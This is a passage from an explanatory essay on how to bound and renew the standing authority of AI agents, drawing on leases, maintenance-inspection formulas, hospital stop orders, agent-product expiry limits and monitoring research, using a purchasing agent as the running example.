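The link also becomes valid again as soon as the condition holds, so after the August closure the agent would regain its authority without the manager's involvement. To end an instruction permanently, the system has to delete the link or record that the condition has failed.

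Testing a condition every time adds little delay. Ibrahim and Li tried their system on synthetic data with up to 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 stored relations, and the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. But the system relies on other components for its facts, so a check can give the wrong result if those facts are wrong. If the planners enter a decision three weeks late, for example, the agent keeps its authority for those three weeks.

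### Delegation envelopes

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a scheme that also covers which evidence an agent may rely on. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it offers a way to write conditions down but no evidence that agents given such conditions make fewer mistakes. A delegation envelope is the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. Leaving out the subscripts for time, they define it as:

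*D* = {*a* ∈ *A* : *σ*(*a*) ∧ *ε*(*a*) ∧ *π*(*a*) ∧ *ι*(*a*)}

An available action is in the envelope if it fits the task, rests on acceptable evidence, follows a permitted method and is within the agent's authority. The agent acts on its own inside the envelope and asks at the boundary. Outside it, the agent must refer the matter to someone else or do nothing.

Whether an action passes these tests is often a matter of judgement, so Armesto and Kolb also give a version in which the agent may act only if the probability that the action passes all four tests is high enough. The required probability can be higher for more serious actions.

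One example is the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." The agent may use the current booking, the current travel policy and airline inventory less than 15 minutes old. For a domestic trip in the same cabin, it may reserve a fare up to 200 above the original and draft a notification. It asks if the increase is close to that limit or the meeting time is missing. It needs approval to buy a ticket or change an international trip.

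The age limit prevents the agent from using airline data more than 15 minutes old, even if nothing contradicts them. The travel policy has no age limit because it changes far less often, and the agent only has to use the current version.

The example doesn't include a check that the meeting is still taking place. If the vendor cancels and somebody clears the meeting time, the agent will notice the missing time and ask. But if the old time stays in the calendar, every check can pass and the agent may reserve a seat to a cancelled meeting.

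Armesto and Kolb also prove that making the tests stricter, without changing anything else, can't add actions to the envelope. A manager can therefore add a condition without accidentally giving the agent more freedom, though it may block some useful orders. They also point out that a series of actions may need its own limits, even if each action is acceptable. The purchasing agent, for example, has a weekly cap but no limit on the total.

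### Two conditions for the purchasing agent

The table turns the two assumptions most worth declaring into conditions on the instruction, which the agent tests before every order.

| | The company still makes the product | The design still uses the part |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | The production schedule, which planners update every Monday | The bill of materials, which is engineering's list of the parts in a product |
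| Threshold | Runs in the next ten weeks need at least 400 units | The current version lists the part, and no approved change removes it in the next ten weeks |
| Maximum age | Eight days since planners last confirmed the schedule | 24 hours since the agent's copy last matched engineering's database |
| If true | Order, provided the other condition is also true | Order, provided the other condition is also true |
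| If false | Order nothing, let the instruction lapse and tell the manager | Order nothing, let the instruction lapse and tell the manager |
| If unknown | Order nothing yet and ask the manager | Order nothing yet and ask the manager |

The threshold of 400 units replaces a simpler test, which was whether any runs remained on the schedule. The simpler test would have worked in June, but it would have failed if stock had fallen to 190 units before the last run, which needed 110. The agent would have bought 500 more units because a run was still scheduled, even though the stock covered that run. An order of 500 normally lasts ten weeks, so the agent should check for about ten weeks of work, with some allowance for slow weeks. If the factory plans only six weeks ahead, the manager can set the threshold at 240 units over six weeks instead.

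The agent has to measure a schedule's age from the date the planners last confirmed it. If that was in March, the schedule is months old, even if the agent downloaded it a second ago. A bill of materials can go a year without changes and still be correct, so the date of its last edit is little help in judging whether it is still valid. The risk with a bill of materials is that the agent is reading an outdated copy.

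An age limit doesn't remove every delay. If the planners take two weeks to enter a decision and the agent then relies on a schedule that is eight days old, the agent is 22 days behind. It would not learn of a decision made on 10 May until 1 June, only just in time for the June order.

"Unknown" covers an unreachable database, data past the age limit, a missing entry, and sources that contradict each other. If the agent treats these cases as true, the original problem returns whenever a data feed breaks. If it treats them as false, every outage ends the instruction, and a manager who has to keep renewing it will probably delete the condition. Asking the manager is low-risk here, because a late order wouldn't matter for roughly three weeks. An agent that restocks an essential medicine might need permission to place one small order while it waits for a reply.

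The agent also has to combine the answers sensibly. It should stop if the design no longer uses the part, even if it can't read the schedule. If one condition is true and the other is unknown, it should ask.

### What a catalogue flag leaves out

Suppose the agent can read only the sales catalogue, not the production schedule. Each product in the catalogue has a field called `active`. The manager writes "the product is still sold", and whoever sets up the agent turns this into `active = true`. This condition is easy to check and seems to mean nearly the same thing.

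But the company may keep selling finished products until September, long after the last production run. The field would then stay true in June and July, and the agent would buy parts both times. Its log would also record that it checked the condition and that the condition held. A manager who skims the log might be more confident than if there had been no condition.

The field can also be false when the assumption is true. Sales staff might switch a product off for a week because the warehouse has run out. The instruction would then lapse just when the factory needs parts to make more.

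The people who maintain the field use it to control what customers can order, and have no reason to keep it accurate for purchasing. It also contains no quantity or date, so it can't show whether the factory will use another 500 units.

Before relying on a field, the manager can work out what it would contain a day and a month after the assumption failed. After the decision on 10 May, the catalogue would look the same at both points, but the production schedule would probably be empty within the month. If no available record would change in time, it is better to tell the agent that it can't check the assumption, and to set an end date or have the agent ask the manager instead.

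If the flag is the only thing the agent can check, the manager should keep the original belief next to it: "Order only while `active` is true, because we take that to mean we still make the product." An agent that later reads an email about the final production run has a reason to doubt the flag. A colleague in sales who sees the instruction can also point out that `active` means something else.

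## Time limits and renewal dates

An end date such as "until 31 May" works even when the agent has no record to check. The purchasing agent's authority ends that day whether the company has dropped the product, changed its design or found a better supplier, and nobody has to know which of these happened.

Distributed systems engineers call this kind of time-limited authority a lease. They have thought hard about how long a lease should last and what can go wrong with it.

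### Leases

Gray and Cheriton proposed the idea in *Leases* (1989) for workstations without disks, which fetched their files from a central server. A workstation kept copies of files it had read, but a copy went out of date whenever someone changed the original. Some systems had the workstation check with the server before every read, which was slow. Others sent every workstation a notice of each change, which failed if a machine crashed or a notice got lost.

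With a lease, the server sends a workstation the file and the right to reread that copy for, say, ten seconds without contacting the server. After that, the workstation must contact the server, which extends the lease and sends a new version if the file has changed. If someone tries to change the file during the lease, the server first requests approval from the workstation, which approves and discards its copy. If the workstation doesn't respond, the server waits until the ten seconds are up and then makes the change.

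The server can't distinguish a workstation that has crashed from one still running behind a broken connection, but in either case the right to use the old copy expires on its own. Unlike a revocation, which must be received to take effect, a lease ends without any message. If the manager had left the company in April, probably nobody would have thought to cancel the purchasing agent's instruction, but it would have expired because nobody would have renewed it.

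Gray and Cheriton contrast this with the Andrew file system, which in effect granted leases that never expired and relied on the server to notify workstations of changes. If a notice didn't get through, a workstation could keep using an outdated file until its next routine check, which ran every ten minutes. The manager's original instruction was similar but had no routine check.

The file server's protection against outdated copies doesn't carry over to standing instructions. The server delays a change until each lease has ended or its holder has agreed, so no workstation ever uses an outdated copy. A company wouldn't delay discontinuing a product until its purchasing agent's authority expired, so the agent's instructions can become outdated before they expire. An expiry on an instruction is closer to the "time-to-live" in the Domain Name System, which translates internet names into addresses.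 A server sets how long others may keep its answer, but the answer can change during that time, and any resulting error has to be discovered some other way. Similarly, an expiry limits how long an agent can act on a false assumption but doesn't prevent it from doing so before then.

### Short and long terms

A short lease shortens the wait when a workstation stops responding and reduces how often the server has to consult a leaseholder that has stopped using the file. A long lease saves messages. If a workstation reads a file *R* times a second and the lease lasts *t* seconds, one request covers the read that prompted it and about *Rt* more, so the number of requests falls by a factor of 1 + *Rt*.

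In a recording of one workstation recompiling a program, *R* was 0.864. At that rate, a ten-second lease would cut checking traffic to about 10% of its level with a check at every read, and the server's total traffic would be only 4.5% higher than with an endless lease. A thirty-second lease would cut checking traffic to about 4%, which is hardly worth the longer waits. According to a later review of *Leases*, these figures come from a mathematical model fed with measurements, not from a test of leases in use. The ten-second figure is of little use for purchasing agents, but the diminishing return from longer terms applies to them too.

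The server can also give different files different terms. A file that many people keep changing might get a term of zero, so workstations check with the server every time they use it. For standard commands that everyone reads and hardly anyone changes, Gray and Cheriton suggest one lease for a whole directory, which the server extends for all workstations at regular intervals. Before changing one of the files, the server stops extending the lease and waits for it to expire.

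A company's product planners could send one message a month that renews every standing instruction tied to a current product. The message would leave out discontinued products, so a purchasing agent's authority to buy for them would end even if the planners didn't know the agent existed.

A workstation may request an extension before its lease runs out to avoid a delay at the next read, but an idle workstation then keeps renewing leases on files that nobody is using. An agent that could renew its own authority would likewise keep renewing authority that nobody needed, with more serious results, so the principal has to renew it.

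### Clocks that disagree

Leases work only if the computers' clocks roughly agree. A fast server clock or a slow workstation clock is dangerous because the workstation keeps using its copy after the lease has ended on the server. The opposite errors only make the workstation renew too early, which adds some messages.

Gray and Cheriton therefore have the workstation stop early. If the server grants a term *t*ₛ, the workstation counts on only

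*t*꜀ = max(0, *t*ₛ − *d* − ε)

where *d* is the time the lease takes to reach it and ε is an allowance for disagreement between the clocks. A lease shorter than *d* + ε is worse than none, since it delays changes without saving the workstation any checks.

A language model gets the date from its inputs, which may be out of date. If the agent's session began on 28 May and the software never updates the date, the model may place the June order as if it were still May. Time zones cause a smaller error of the same kind, because 31 May ends 16 hours later in Los Angeles than in Tokyo. The manager can avoid both problems by having the system that sends or pays for orders check the date against its own clock, and by writing the time zone into the instruction.

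*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) puts an agent acting past its time limit in the same class of security threat as an agent overspending its budget. It proposes digital credentials that tie an agent's authority to a responsible person and a time limit, so other software can check the limit without relying on the agent.

### How often to renew

Suppose the manager has a second agent, which spends $400 a day advertising the product. On average, something changes once every 200 days that makes the advertising pointless, and the agent can't detect it from anything it reads. Each renewal takes $20 worth of the manager's time. When the manager finds such a change at a renewal, they correct the instruction and the agent starts again.

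Let *c* be the cost of a renewal, λ the rate at which assumptions fail per day, *L* the loss per day of acting on a false one, and *T* the number of days between renewals. Renewals then cost *c*/*T* a day. The chance of a failure during one term is about λ*T*. A failure is about equally likely at any point in the term, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the term, or *T*/2 days, and costs *LT*/2. That makes an expected loss of λ*LT*²/2 per term, or λ*LT*/2 per day. Adding the two gives

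cost per day ≈ *c*/*T* + λ*LT*/2

The cost is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*T*² + λ*L*/2, is zero, which gives the best interval:

*T*\* = √(2*c*/(λ*L*))

With *c* = $20, λ = 1/200 and *L* = $400, *T*\* is √20, or about 4.5 days, and the total cost is about $9 a day. Half of that is spent on renewals and half on wasted advertising, since the two costs are always equal at the best interval.

The manager may be away when a renewal is due. Suppose one renewal in ten is late, and each late renewal interrupts useful advertising at a cost of $300. This adds an expected $30 to the cost of every renewal, so the effective *c* is $50 and *T*\* rises to about 7 days. The last column of the table includes this cost.

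| Days between renewals | Renewals, per day | Wasted advertising, per day | Total per day | Total per day with late renewals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | $1.00 | $21.00 | $51.00 |
| 4.5 | $4.44 | $4.50 | $8.94 | $15.61 |
| 7 | $2.86 | $7.00 | $9.86 | $14.14 |
| 14 | $1.43 | $14.00 | $15.43 | $17.57 |
| 30 | $0.67 | $30.00 | $30.67 | $31.67 |

Monthly renewal, which many people would probably choose without doing the calculation, costs more than three times the minimum when renewals are punctual. Smaller mistakes hardly matter. Renewing weekly instead of every 4.5 days costs less than a dollar a day extra, and an interval twice or half the best one costs only 25% more. The square root in the formula also reduces the effect of errors in the estimates. Nobody will know λ precisely, but a manager who guesses it four times too high or too low gets an interval that is wrong by a factor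 of two, and again pays 25% more.

Preventing late renewals can be cheaper than adjusting the interval for them. A reminder that halved the number of late renewals would lower the effective *c* to $35 and the lowest daily cost from about $14 to $12.

By the same formula, a long term is fine for some instructions, such as one to forward anything from the tax office to an accountant. If that instruction's assumptions fail once in 1,000 days and a failure costs $1 a day, a $20 renewal is worth doing every 200 days.

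### Where the formula comes from

Maintenance engineers face the same problem with equipment, such as a standby generator, whose failure can go unnoticed until someone inspects it. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published the best-known solution in 1963. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes their model, in which each inspection has a fixed cost and each unit of time between a failure and its discovery has another. Inspections in the model are instantaneous and always find the failure. Barlow and colleagues choose the inspection times that minimize the expected total cost up to the discovery.

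Their general method handles equipment whose failure rate changes with age, but it takes trial and error to find the first inspection time. If the failure rate is constant, the inspections are evenly spaced and the best interval satisfies

*e*^(λ*T*) − λ*T* − 1 = λ*c*/*L*

When λ*T* is small, the left side is close to (λ*T*)²/2, which leads back to the square-root formula. The textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* reaches the formula by the same approximation. For the advertising agent, the exact interval is 4.46 days, and the formula gives 4.47. The cost estimate is less accurate at long intervals. At 30 days, λ*T* is 0.15, and the exact cost is about $29 a day, compared with an estimate of $31.

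A more precise schedule helps little, even in harder cases. Kaio and Osaki compared the exact schedule with three simpler ones for equipment that fails more often as it ages, and all three simpler schedules came within half a percent of the lowest cost.

### Uneven risks, missed failures and lumpy losses

The rate at which assumptions fail varies if the company makes its decisions at known times. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* replaces the fixed interval with a varying number of checks per day. In this notation, the best number at time *t* is √(*Lr*(*t*)/(2*c*)), where *r*(*t*) is the failure rate, so the principal should check twice as often when the rate is four times as high. If management reviews its products every May, one renewal date just after the meeting is more useful than several spread over the spring. For people who can't estimate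 the failure rate, Keller also gives a schedule that minimizes the worst-case expected cost.

The assumption that every review finds the failure is harder to defend. If each review misses it with probability *b*, the average delay before discovery grows from *T*/2 to (*T*/2)(1 + *b*)/(1 − *b*). The delay triples when *b* = 0.5. The best review interval for the advertising agent then falls to 2.6 days, and the cost rises from about $9 to $15 a day.

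Even this is optimistic, because it treats each review as a new chance to notice. A manager who hasn't heard on Monday that the product has gone may well still not know by Thursday, and one who renews without thinking will miss it every time. In either case, renewing more often wastes money, and it would be better to send the renewal request to someone in product planning.

Kaio and Osaki found that when inspections can miss failures, the first interval should be longer than the rest. In one of their examples, equipment fails once in 50 days on average and each inspection has a 10% chance of missing a failure. The best plan is to inspect after 15.1 days and then every 13.4 days. The equipment certainly works on day one, but it may already have failed when an inspection finds nothing. Similarly, an instruction may already be out of date when a fallible manager renews it.

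The formula also assumes that losses build up steadily, as they do with daily advertising. The purchasing agent, however, buys nothing for about ten weeks and then spends $9,000 at once. At a failure rate of 1/200 a day, there is about a 30% chance that something has changed since the last order, so the expected loss is near $2,700 if the change would make the parts worthless. A $20 review before each order is clearly worthwhile, so the manager should let the authority expire after every order instead of on a set date.

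### Stop orders in hospitals

Some of the best evidence on the effects of automatic expiry comes from hospitals. An antibiotic prescription is a standing instruction to nurses, and doctors often write it before test results show whether the patient needs the drug. An automatic stop order ends the prescription after a set time unless a doctor renews it.

Treatment can continue for too long when an order has no stop date. *Reduction of unnecessary antibiotic days* describes a newborn intensive care unit that found it was giving antibiotics for longer than necessary because doctors were slow to cancel them. The hospital's software did not stop orders automatically, so from January 2020 the unit required staff to enter a stop date with each order.

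Oliver, Quinn and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Four-Day Automatic-Stop Orders on the Duration of Antibiotic Treatment*, compared 167 patients treated before a community hospital reinstated automatic four-day stops on antibiotic orders with 195 treated afterwards. Median treatment duration fell from 6.2 days to 5 (*p* = 0.02). Oliver and colleagues identified no safety concerns, but with so few patients they could easily have missed a rare harm. The policy exempted meningitis, bloodstream infections and several other conditions in which a missed dose could be especially dangerous.

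The benefit of a time limit may not last. In 2017 the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto put a 72-hour stop date on two powerful antibiotics, vancomycin and meropenem. *Long-term Impact of Automatic Stop Orders on Prolonged Broad Spectrum Antimicrobial therapy* (Dash, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of courses lasting more than 72 hours fell from 44% in the six months before the change to 38% in the six months after. From 2018 to 2024, however, 35% of vancomycin courses and 63% of meropenem courses ran past 72 hours, and Dash and colleagues conclude that the hospital had not sustained the reduction.

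Doctors may have got used to renewing the drugs, or there may have been few needless courses left to stop. In a review covering 2021 to 2023, about nine in ten of the long courses counted as appropriate. But a course counted as appropriate if the hospital's own specialists had approved it, so the review can't show whether they approved too many.

All of these are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes at the hospital could account for the difference. *Antibiotic Review Kit for Hospitals (ARK-Hospital)* (Llewelyn and Gray, 2022) reports a stronger design, a trial that introduced a programme at 39 British hospitals in random order. The programme encouraged doctors to stop unneeded antibiotics when they reviewed a patient, and it produced a lasting fall in antibiotic use. The trial is therefore evidence about reviews more than about automatic expiry.

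The programme's effect on deaths is less clear. Across 7,160,421 admissions, it was associated with an immediate 2.7% fall in deaths within 30 days and a sustained 3.0% rise, but both confidence intervals include zero. Llewelyn and Gray attribute these inconsistent results to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. That is plausible, but the interval for the sustained change extends to a 6.2% rise, above the trial's 5% margin for judging the programme no worse than usual care.

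### Gaps in treatment

The clearest evidence of harm comes from *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, 2005), a study of a 750-bed teaching hospital. The hospital generally approved antibiotics for three days, and junior doctors had to request a renewal before the third day. On the second day, staff put a reminder sticker on the patient's paper chart. But the doctors ordered drugs by computer and often didn't see the sticker, and the computer gave no warning.

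Of 261 junior doctors surveyed, 83% had seen at least one unintended gap in antibiotic treatment in the previous three months, and 13% saw one at least daily. Several doctors may have noticed the same gap, and the survey didn't measure how many patients came to harm. Some gaps went on indefinitely because nobody knew whether a colleague had stopped the drug on purpose.

The same hospital also had the opposite problem of orders that lasted too long. Of the doctors surveyed, 51% reported cancelling a drug several hours late because the computer scattered a patient's prescriptions over many screens. If someone called off a procedure, the software did not cancel the drugs that went with it. Much like the June order, those prescriptions depended on an assumption that had become false without any alert.

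Safer designs choose the expiry time carefully and include a warning. *Successful establishment and five-year sustainability of a neonatal-specific antimicrobial stewardship program* describes a newborn unit that set antimicrobial orders to stop automatically at 48 hours, after finding that positive blood cultures took 22.9 hours on average to show growth. By the time an order expired, the test would usually have shown whether the baby needed the drug. Doctors could opt out of the automatic stop when prescribing, and a daily alert served as a backup.

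The review *Stop in Time* includes work by Tolia and colleagues, who used a stop without any alert in the first week of life and saw no increase in adverse events. The design relied on infection being rare in these babies, so stopping was usually right even if the doctor forgot about it. For an agent that renews a company's insurance, stopping is usually wrong. In the advertising example, raising the cost of an interruption from $300 to $30,000 would lengthen the best interval from 7 days to about 55.

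### Default expiry in agent products

Some agent software now sets an expiry automatically. Claude Code is a programming agent that can repeat a task on a schedule, such as checking every half hour whether a build has finished. According to its maker, Anthropic, a repeating task expires seven days after it is created, to limit "how long a forgotten loop can run." *Claude Code Deep Dive* (2026) reports that the limit was three days in March 2026. WorkBuddy, another agent product, also has a three-day limit, according to its *Scheduled Tasks* documentation.

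The seven-day limit starts when the task is created, and closing and reopening the session doesn't reset it. A user who wants to continue has to cancel the task and create it again, which at least involves looking at what it does. Unlike a lease, an expired task runs once more before deleting itself, as do WorkBuddy's tasks. The final run is harmless for a task that checks a build, but a purchasing agent on the same scheduler could place an extra order.

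The seven-day limit also covers the tasks that need it least, because they run only while a Claude Code session is open and stop when it closes. For longer work, Anthropic points users to scheduled tasks that run on its own servers or in its desktop application. The server version keeps running when the user's computer is off, which makes it much easier to forget. Anthropic presents both as ways around the limit, so a standing instruction that uses either should include an end date, as should one that uses OpenClaw's schedules.

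### Expiry in payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open standard for purchases by AI agents. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for secure sign-in. Under AP2, a user who will not be present for a purchase signs an "open mandate", a digital record of what the agent may buy, from whom and within what limits. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs a "closed mandate" for that purchase. The merchant checks both mandates with ordinary software, so enforcing the limits doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

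AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends giving an open mandate the shortest life that still lets the agent finish its task. This is advice, not a default, and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* makes the expiry field optional in its format for closed checkout mandates. Its sample open mandate, for a pair of limited-edition trainers, lasts one hour.

An hour is enough for a mandate to buy trainers that are in stock. But AP2's examples include buying shoes when their price drops below $100, which could take months. The user then can't know the shortest time limit that would let the agent finish, and a cautious user may choose an expiry date so late that it protects very little. A shorter mandate with renewals would work better, since the user may well have bought other shoes before the price drops.

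A standing instruction such as the manager's has no end, so the advice gives no date for it. The current version of AP2 avoids this problem by forbidding an agent to use one open mandate for several purchases. Its rule for listing the permitted items also can't divide them among several orders. The manager would therefore have to sign a new mandate each time the factory needed parts, about once every ten weeks.

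## Choosing what should make the agent check in

Approving one order every ten weeks is easy, but if the agent buys 300 different parts, each about that often, the manager would have to approve about 30 orders a week, or six every working day. Most of those orders would have nothing wrong with them. Check-in triggers would cut the number of approvals, because the agent would ask only when something suggests the manager should take another look.

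The manager has to choose the triggers, since an agent can't watch everything that might matter. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, distinguishes two errors: intrusion, when an agent acts on a trigger it should have ignored, and missed help, when it ignores one it should have acted on. Adding triggers usually reduces missed help but increases intrusion.

### Signposts

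Check-in triggers resemble the signposts in RAND's method. Dewar and colleagues require a signpost to indicate clearly that an assumption's vulnerability is changing. Such clarity is difficult to achieve because the sign must be both unambiguous and genuine, not something used to mislead the planners.

Ambiguity is usually the harder problem. In one future imagined for the Army, the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman. A single UN intervention would hardly prove that this was happening, and even seven in a row might not. Planners therefore have to judge how many interventions would be enough, given any counterexamples. Falling sales are similarly ambiguous for the purchasing agent. One bad month means little, but the manager could tell the agent to check in after three in a row.

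A genuine sign is one that nobody has a reason to fake. The supplier's salesperson who warns that the part is about to run out may be telling the truth or may be trying to bring forward an order. The production schedule is a better source because planners gain nothing by misleading a purchasing agent.

Some signposts are several steps removed from the assumption. Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic that made sense only if gas prices stayed high. That depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet share of the market to 35%. Shell's planners thought the limit might end if the Soviet Union opened up politically, and they listed people who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. Eight years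 later, Dewar and colleagues still expected the limit to end, so the sign came very early. They took the story from a book on strategic planning, and people tend to remember successes like this better than signposts that turned out not to matter.

How early a warning has to come depends on how long the response takes. The purchasing agent can cancel a planned order in seconds, so a warning the day before is enough. If the company had a supply contract with 60 days' notice, the same warning would come about two months too late. RAND advises acting now in such cases, which here might mean negotiating a shorter notice period.

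Planners can also wait to monitor some signposts until another one appears. The agent might look only at monthly sales at first, and start reading the planners' meeting notes if sales fall.

### Watching the reasons behind a plan

A manager could think of dozens of signposts for one part. *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998) describes a way to get a shorter list from the plan itself. The paper is about planners, which are programs that find a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Planning a large military operation can take days, and the world may change before the program finishes.

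In their method, the program records the facts that each choice depends on as it makes the choice, then monitors them. When one of those facts changes, the program considers whether to change the plan, and it ignores all other changes. If a different plan is warranted, it adds steps, cuts steps it no longer needs, or switches to an alternative.

Some monitors check for changes that affect the current plan. If the plan has a helicopter landing in Pittsburgh, the program checks for fog there. If the plan involves loading all the packages in Pittsburgh, the program checks for new packages. Other monitors track options that the program rejected. If landing in Washington would have been better but the weather was bad, the program checks whether the weather has cleared. Without such a monitor, the program could carry out a workable plan without detecting that a better one had become available.

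The manager could do the same by writing down reasons on 1 March: "We order 500 units because the factory uses that many in ten weeks. We use this supplier because the other approved one charges $17 but takes eight weeks to deliver." The manager can find something to watch in each reason, including the other supplier's delivery time, which the agent would never learn from dealing with the current one. But the note contains only the reasons the manager had in mind, and "we still make this product" was not among them, so the manager still needs the tests that uncover unstated assumptions.

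Veloso and colleagues tested such monitors in a planning program called Prodigy. In an artificial problem with up to 30 steps, they changed the world partway through so that a shorter route to the goal opened up. The program with monitors switched to it and finished sooner. In another test, they changed a fact the plan depended on so that it was no longer true. With monitors, the program found a correct plan, but without them it produced one that would have failed. In a military example, the program had to plan how to destroy every crossing over a river, and it added a step when it learned of a new crossing.

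Dannenhauer and Cox (2017), in *Rationale-Based Visual Planning Monitors for Cognitive Systems*, put similar monitors into a different planning program. One block was on fire, and the extinguisher was inside a box at the bottom of a tower of up to 100 blocks. When the fire went out early, the program stopped planning how to unstack the tower and needed only 20 steps, however tall the tower was. When the fire went out later, the program had already done much of the unnecessary planning.

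These experiments show that monitors can catch changes that matter. They provide little evidence about how often monitors would go off unnecessarily, because the researchers picked changes that affected the plan. Veloso and colleagues had also not yet built the deliberation step, and checking facts added almost no overhead to their program.

Deliberation needs a test of whether a changed fact affects the decision. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measure this by regret, which is how far the safest plan could fall short of the best one if the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds. In one of their tasks, a sweet factory chooses a blend of ingredients. The true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend is the same at either price, so the regret is zero. The true price of maltose does change the best blend,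 and if the agent doesn't know it, even the safest blend could earn about 9% less than the best one. By this measure, a rise in the price of the manager's part from $18 to $19 needs no trigger, because the manager would still place the order.

Agents left to pick their own questions don't apply this test well. Tang and colleagues gave four models 43 planning tasks with missing facts that the models could learn by asking an operator. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan, and 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that made no difference. A manager who knows which facts matter should therefore name them in the instructions.

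### When a check is worth its cost

Even a fact that matters may not be worth checking. Boutilier, in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, considers a journey from A to C by way of B, where the road from B to C may be closed. A traveller who checks at B can take a detour, while one who doesn't check has to turn back at the closure. The value of checking is

P(failure) × (value of the repaired plan − value if the failure comes to light late)

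Suppose there is a 5% chance that engineers have revised the part since the last order. If the agent finds out before ordering, it buys the new version, and the order is worth $900 to the company. If it finds out after delivery, the supplier exchanges the parts for a $600 fee, which leaves $300. Checking is worth 0.05 × ($900 − $300) = $30, so the agent should check if doing so costs less than $30. It should spend $15 on ten minutes of an engineer's time but not $200 on a design review.

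The formula leaves out the case in which nothing has changed, because the agent then places the same order with or without the check. The check's value depends heavily on the cost of finding out late. If the supplier refused exchanges and the company had to write off $9,000 of parts, the same check would be worth at least $450. If the agent could do nothing useful with the warning, the check would be worth nothing, however likely the failure.

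An early check may add little if a later one will catch the same failure. Suppose the agent could also ask the engineer four weeks ahead, when there is a 3% chance that the design has already changed. If it has, the extra notice would save $50 by avoiding a rush order. Since the agent will check again on the day it orders, the early check is worth 0.03 × $50 = $1.50. Some failures correct themselves, such as a traffic jam that clears before the traveller reaches it. Early checks are worth more when waiting removes good alternatives, for instance if the new version takes eight weeks to arrive.

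Checks can also give wrong answers, so Boutilier's model includes the probability of each kind of error. Suppose the engineer misses 20% of real revisions and, when no revision has taken effect, reports one 10% of the time. A false report delays the order, at a cost of $100. On average, correct warnings are worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $600 = $24 per check, and false ones cost 0.95 × 0.1 × $100 = $9.50. The difference is $14.50, which no longer covers the engineer's $15. Even after a warning from this engineer, the probability of a revision is only about 30%, up from 5%. Boutilier therefore has the agent keep a running probability that each fact holds and update it after every report.

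Working out the best set of checks for a whole plan quickly becomes impractical, because each check affects the value of the others. With *n* facts that can each be true or false, there are 2ⁿ possible situations and up to 2ⁿ sets of checks to choose from. Boutilier's computer took about 2 hours 40 minutes to find the exact solution for one three-step plan, and had not finished another after 21 hours.

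Boutilier's shortcut treats each fact as if it were the only one that could fail, solves those small problems separately and combines the results. The agent makes every check that appears in any of the solutions, and abandons the plan if any solution includes abandoning it. The shortcut took 5.78 seconds on the first plan. Its decisions were worth about 5% less than the best ones on average, and 17% less in the worst case. The simplest version can miss cases where several small risks together would justify abandoning the plan.

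A manager can likewise judge each trigger separately, but should then look for overlaps. Boutilier's model assumes that facts stop being true independently of one another, which is often not the case in a company. If management drops a product made of 40 parts, the 40 instructions for buying those parts become outdated at once, and the agent can ask about all of them in one question.

The probabilities in these sums are guesses. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model supply them. Their agent estimates how likely each answer to a question is and how much it would improve the outcome, and asks the user only if the expected gain outweighs the bother to the user. Two older models using this rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 test conditions, which included guessing games, medical diagnosis and shopping. However, those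 tasks involved uncertainty at the time of the request and did not test facts that change weeks later.

The cost of a check also depends on what does the checking. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) gave agents monitoring tasks, such as reporting when a share price reached $500. Some agents had only a sleep tool, which let them pause for a set time and look again, while others could use a tool that waited for a condition and then woke them. When the tasks lasted up to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 cost $4.65 and completed 56% of them with the sleep tool, compared with $0.48 and 69% with the waiting tool.

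In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) pair a large agent with a much smaller model that monitors the screen. The small model describes what is on the screen, such as a new dialog box, and ordinary code compares the description with fixed thresholds to determine whether to interrupt. Su and colleagues divide the work this way because small models read a screen reliably but make poor decisions. On 100 desktop tasks, this cut non-reasoning time by a third, with about the same success rate.

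Both designs suit a purchasing agent better than having a large model reread the production schedule every hour. They also depend less on the model remembering what to watch for, an ability that *PM-Bench* (2026) tests over a simulated week.

### False alarms

The manager's attention is the scarce resource once checks take little effort to run. Suppose an assumption fails on 0.5% of days, and a trigger goes off on 90% of those days and 2% of the others. In 1,000 days, the assumption fails five times on average, and the trigger catches 4.5 of those failures. It also goes off on 2% of the other 995 days, which adds 19.9 false alarms. Only 4.5 of the 24.4 alarms, or 18%, are real.

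*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that the false-alarm rate is what limits the performance of software that looks for intruders in computer systems, because real intrusions are so rare.

For a single part, 18% is acceptable, because an alarm every six weeks takes the manager a few minutes and may prevent a $9,000 mistake. With 300 parts, the manager would get about seven alarms a day, more than the six orders a day that the triggers were meant to save them from approving. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every alarm is expensive and that ignoring them makes the detector useless. A manager who gets seven a day may start out responding to each one and end up ignoring them, approving the orders out of habit.

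The table shows what happens if the manager raises the threshold or adds a second signal that is as accurate as the first. At the higher threshold, the signal is assumed to catch 60% of failures and give a false alarm on 0.2% of days without a failure.

| When the agent asks | Failures caught, out of 5 | False alarms in 1,000 days | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
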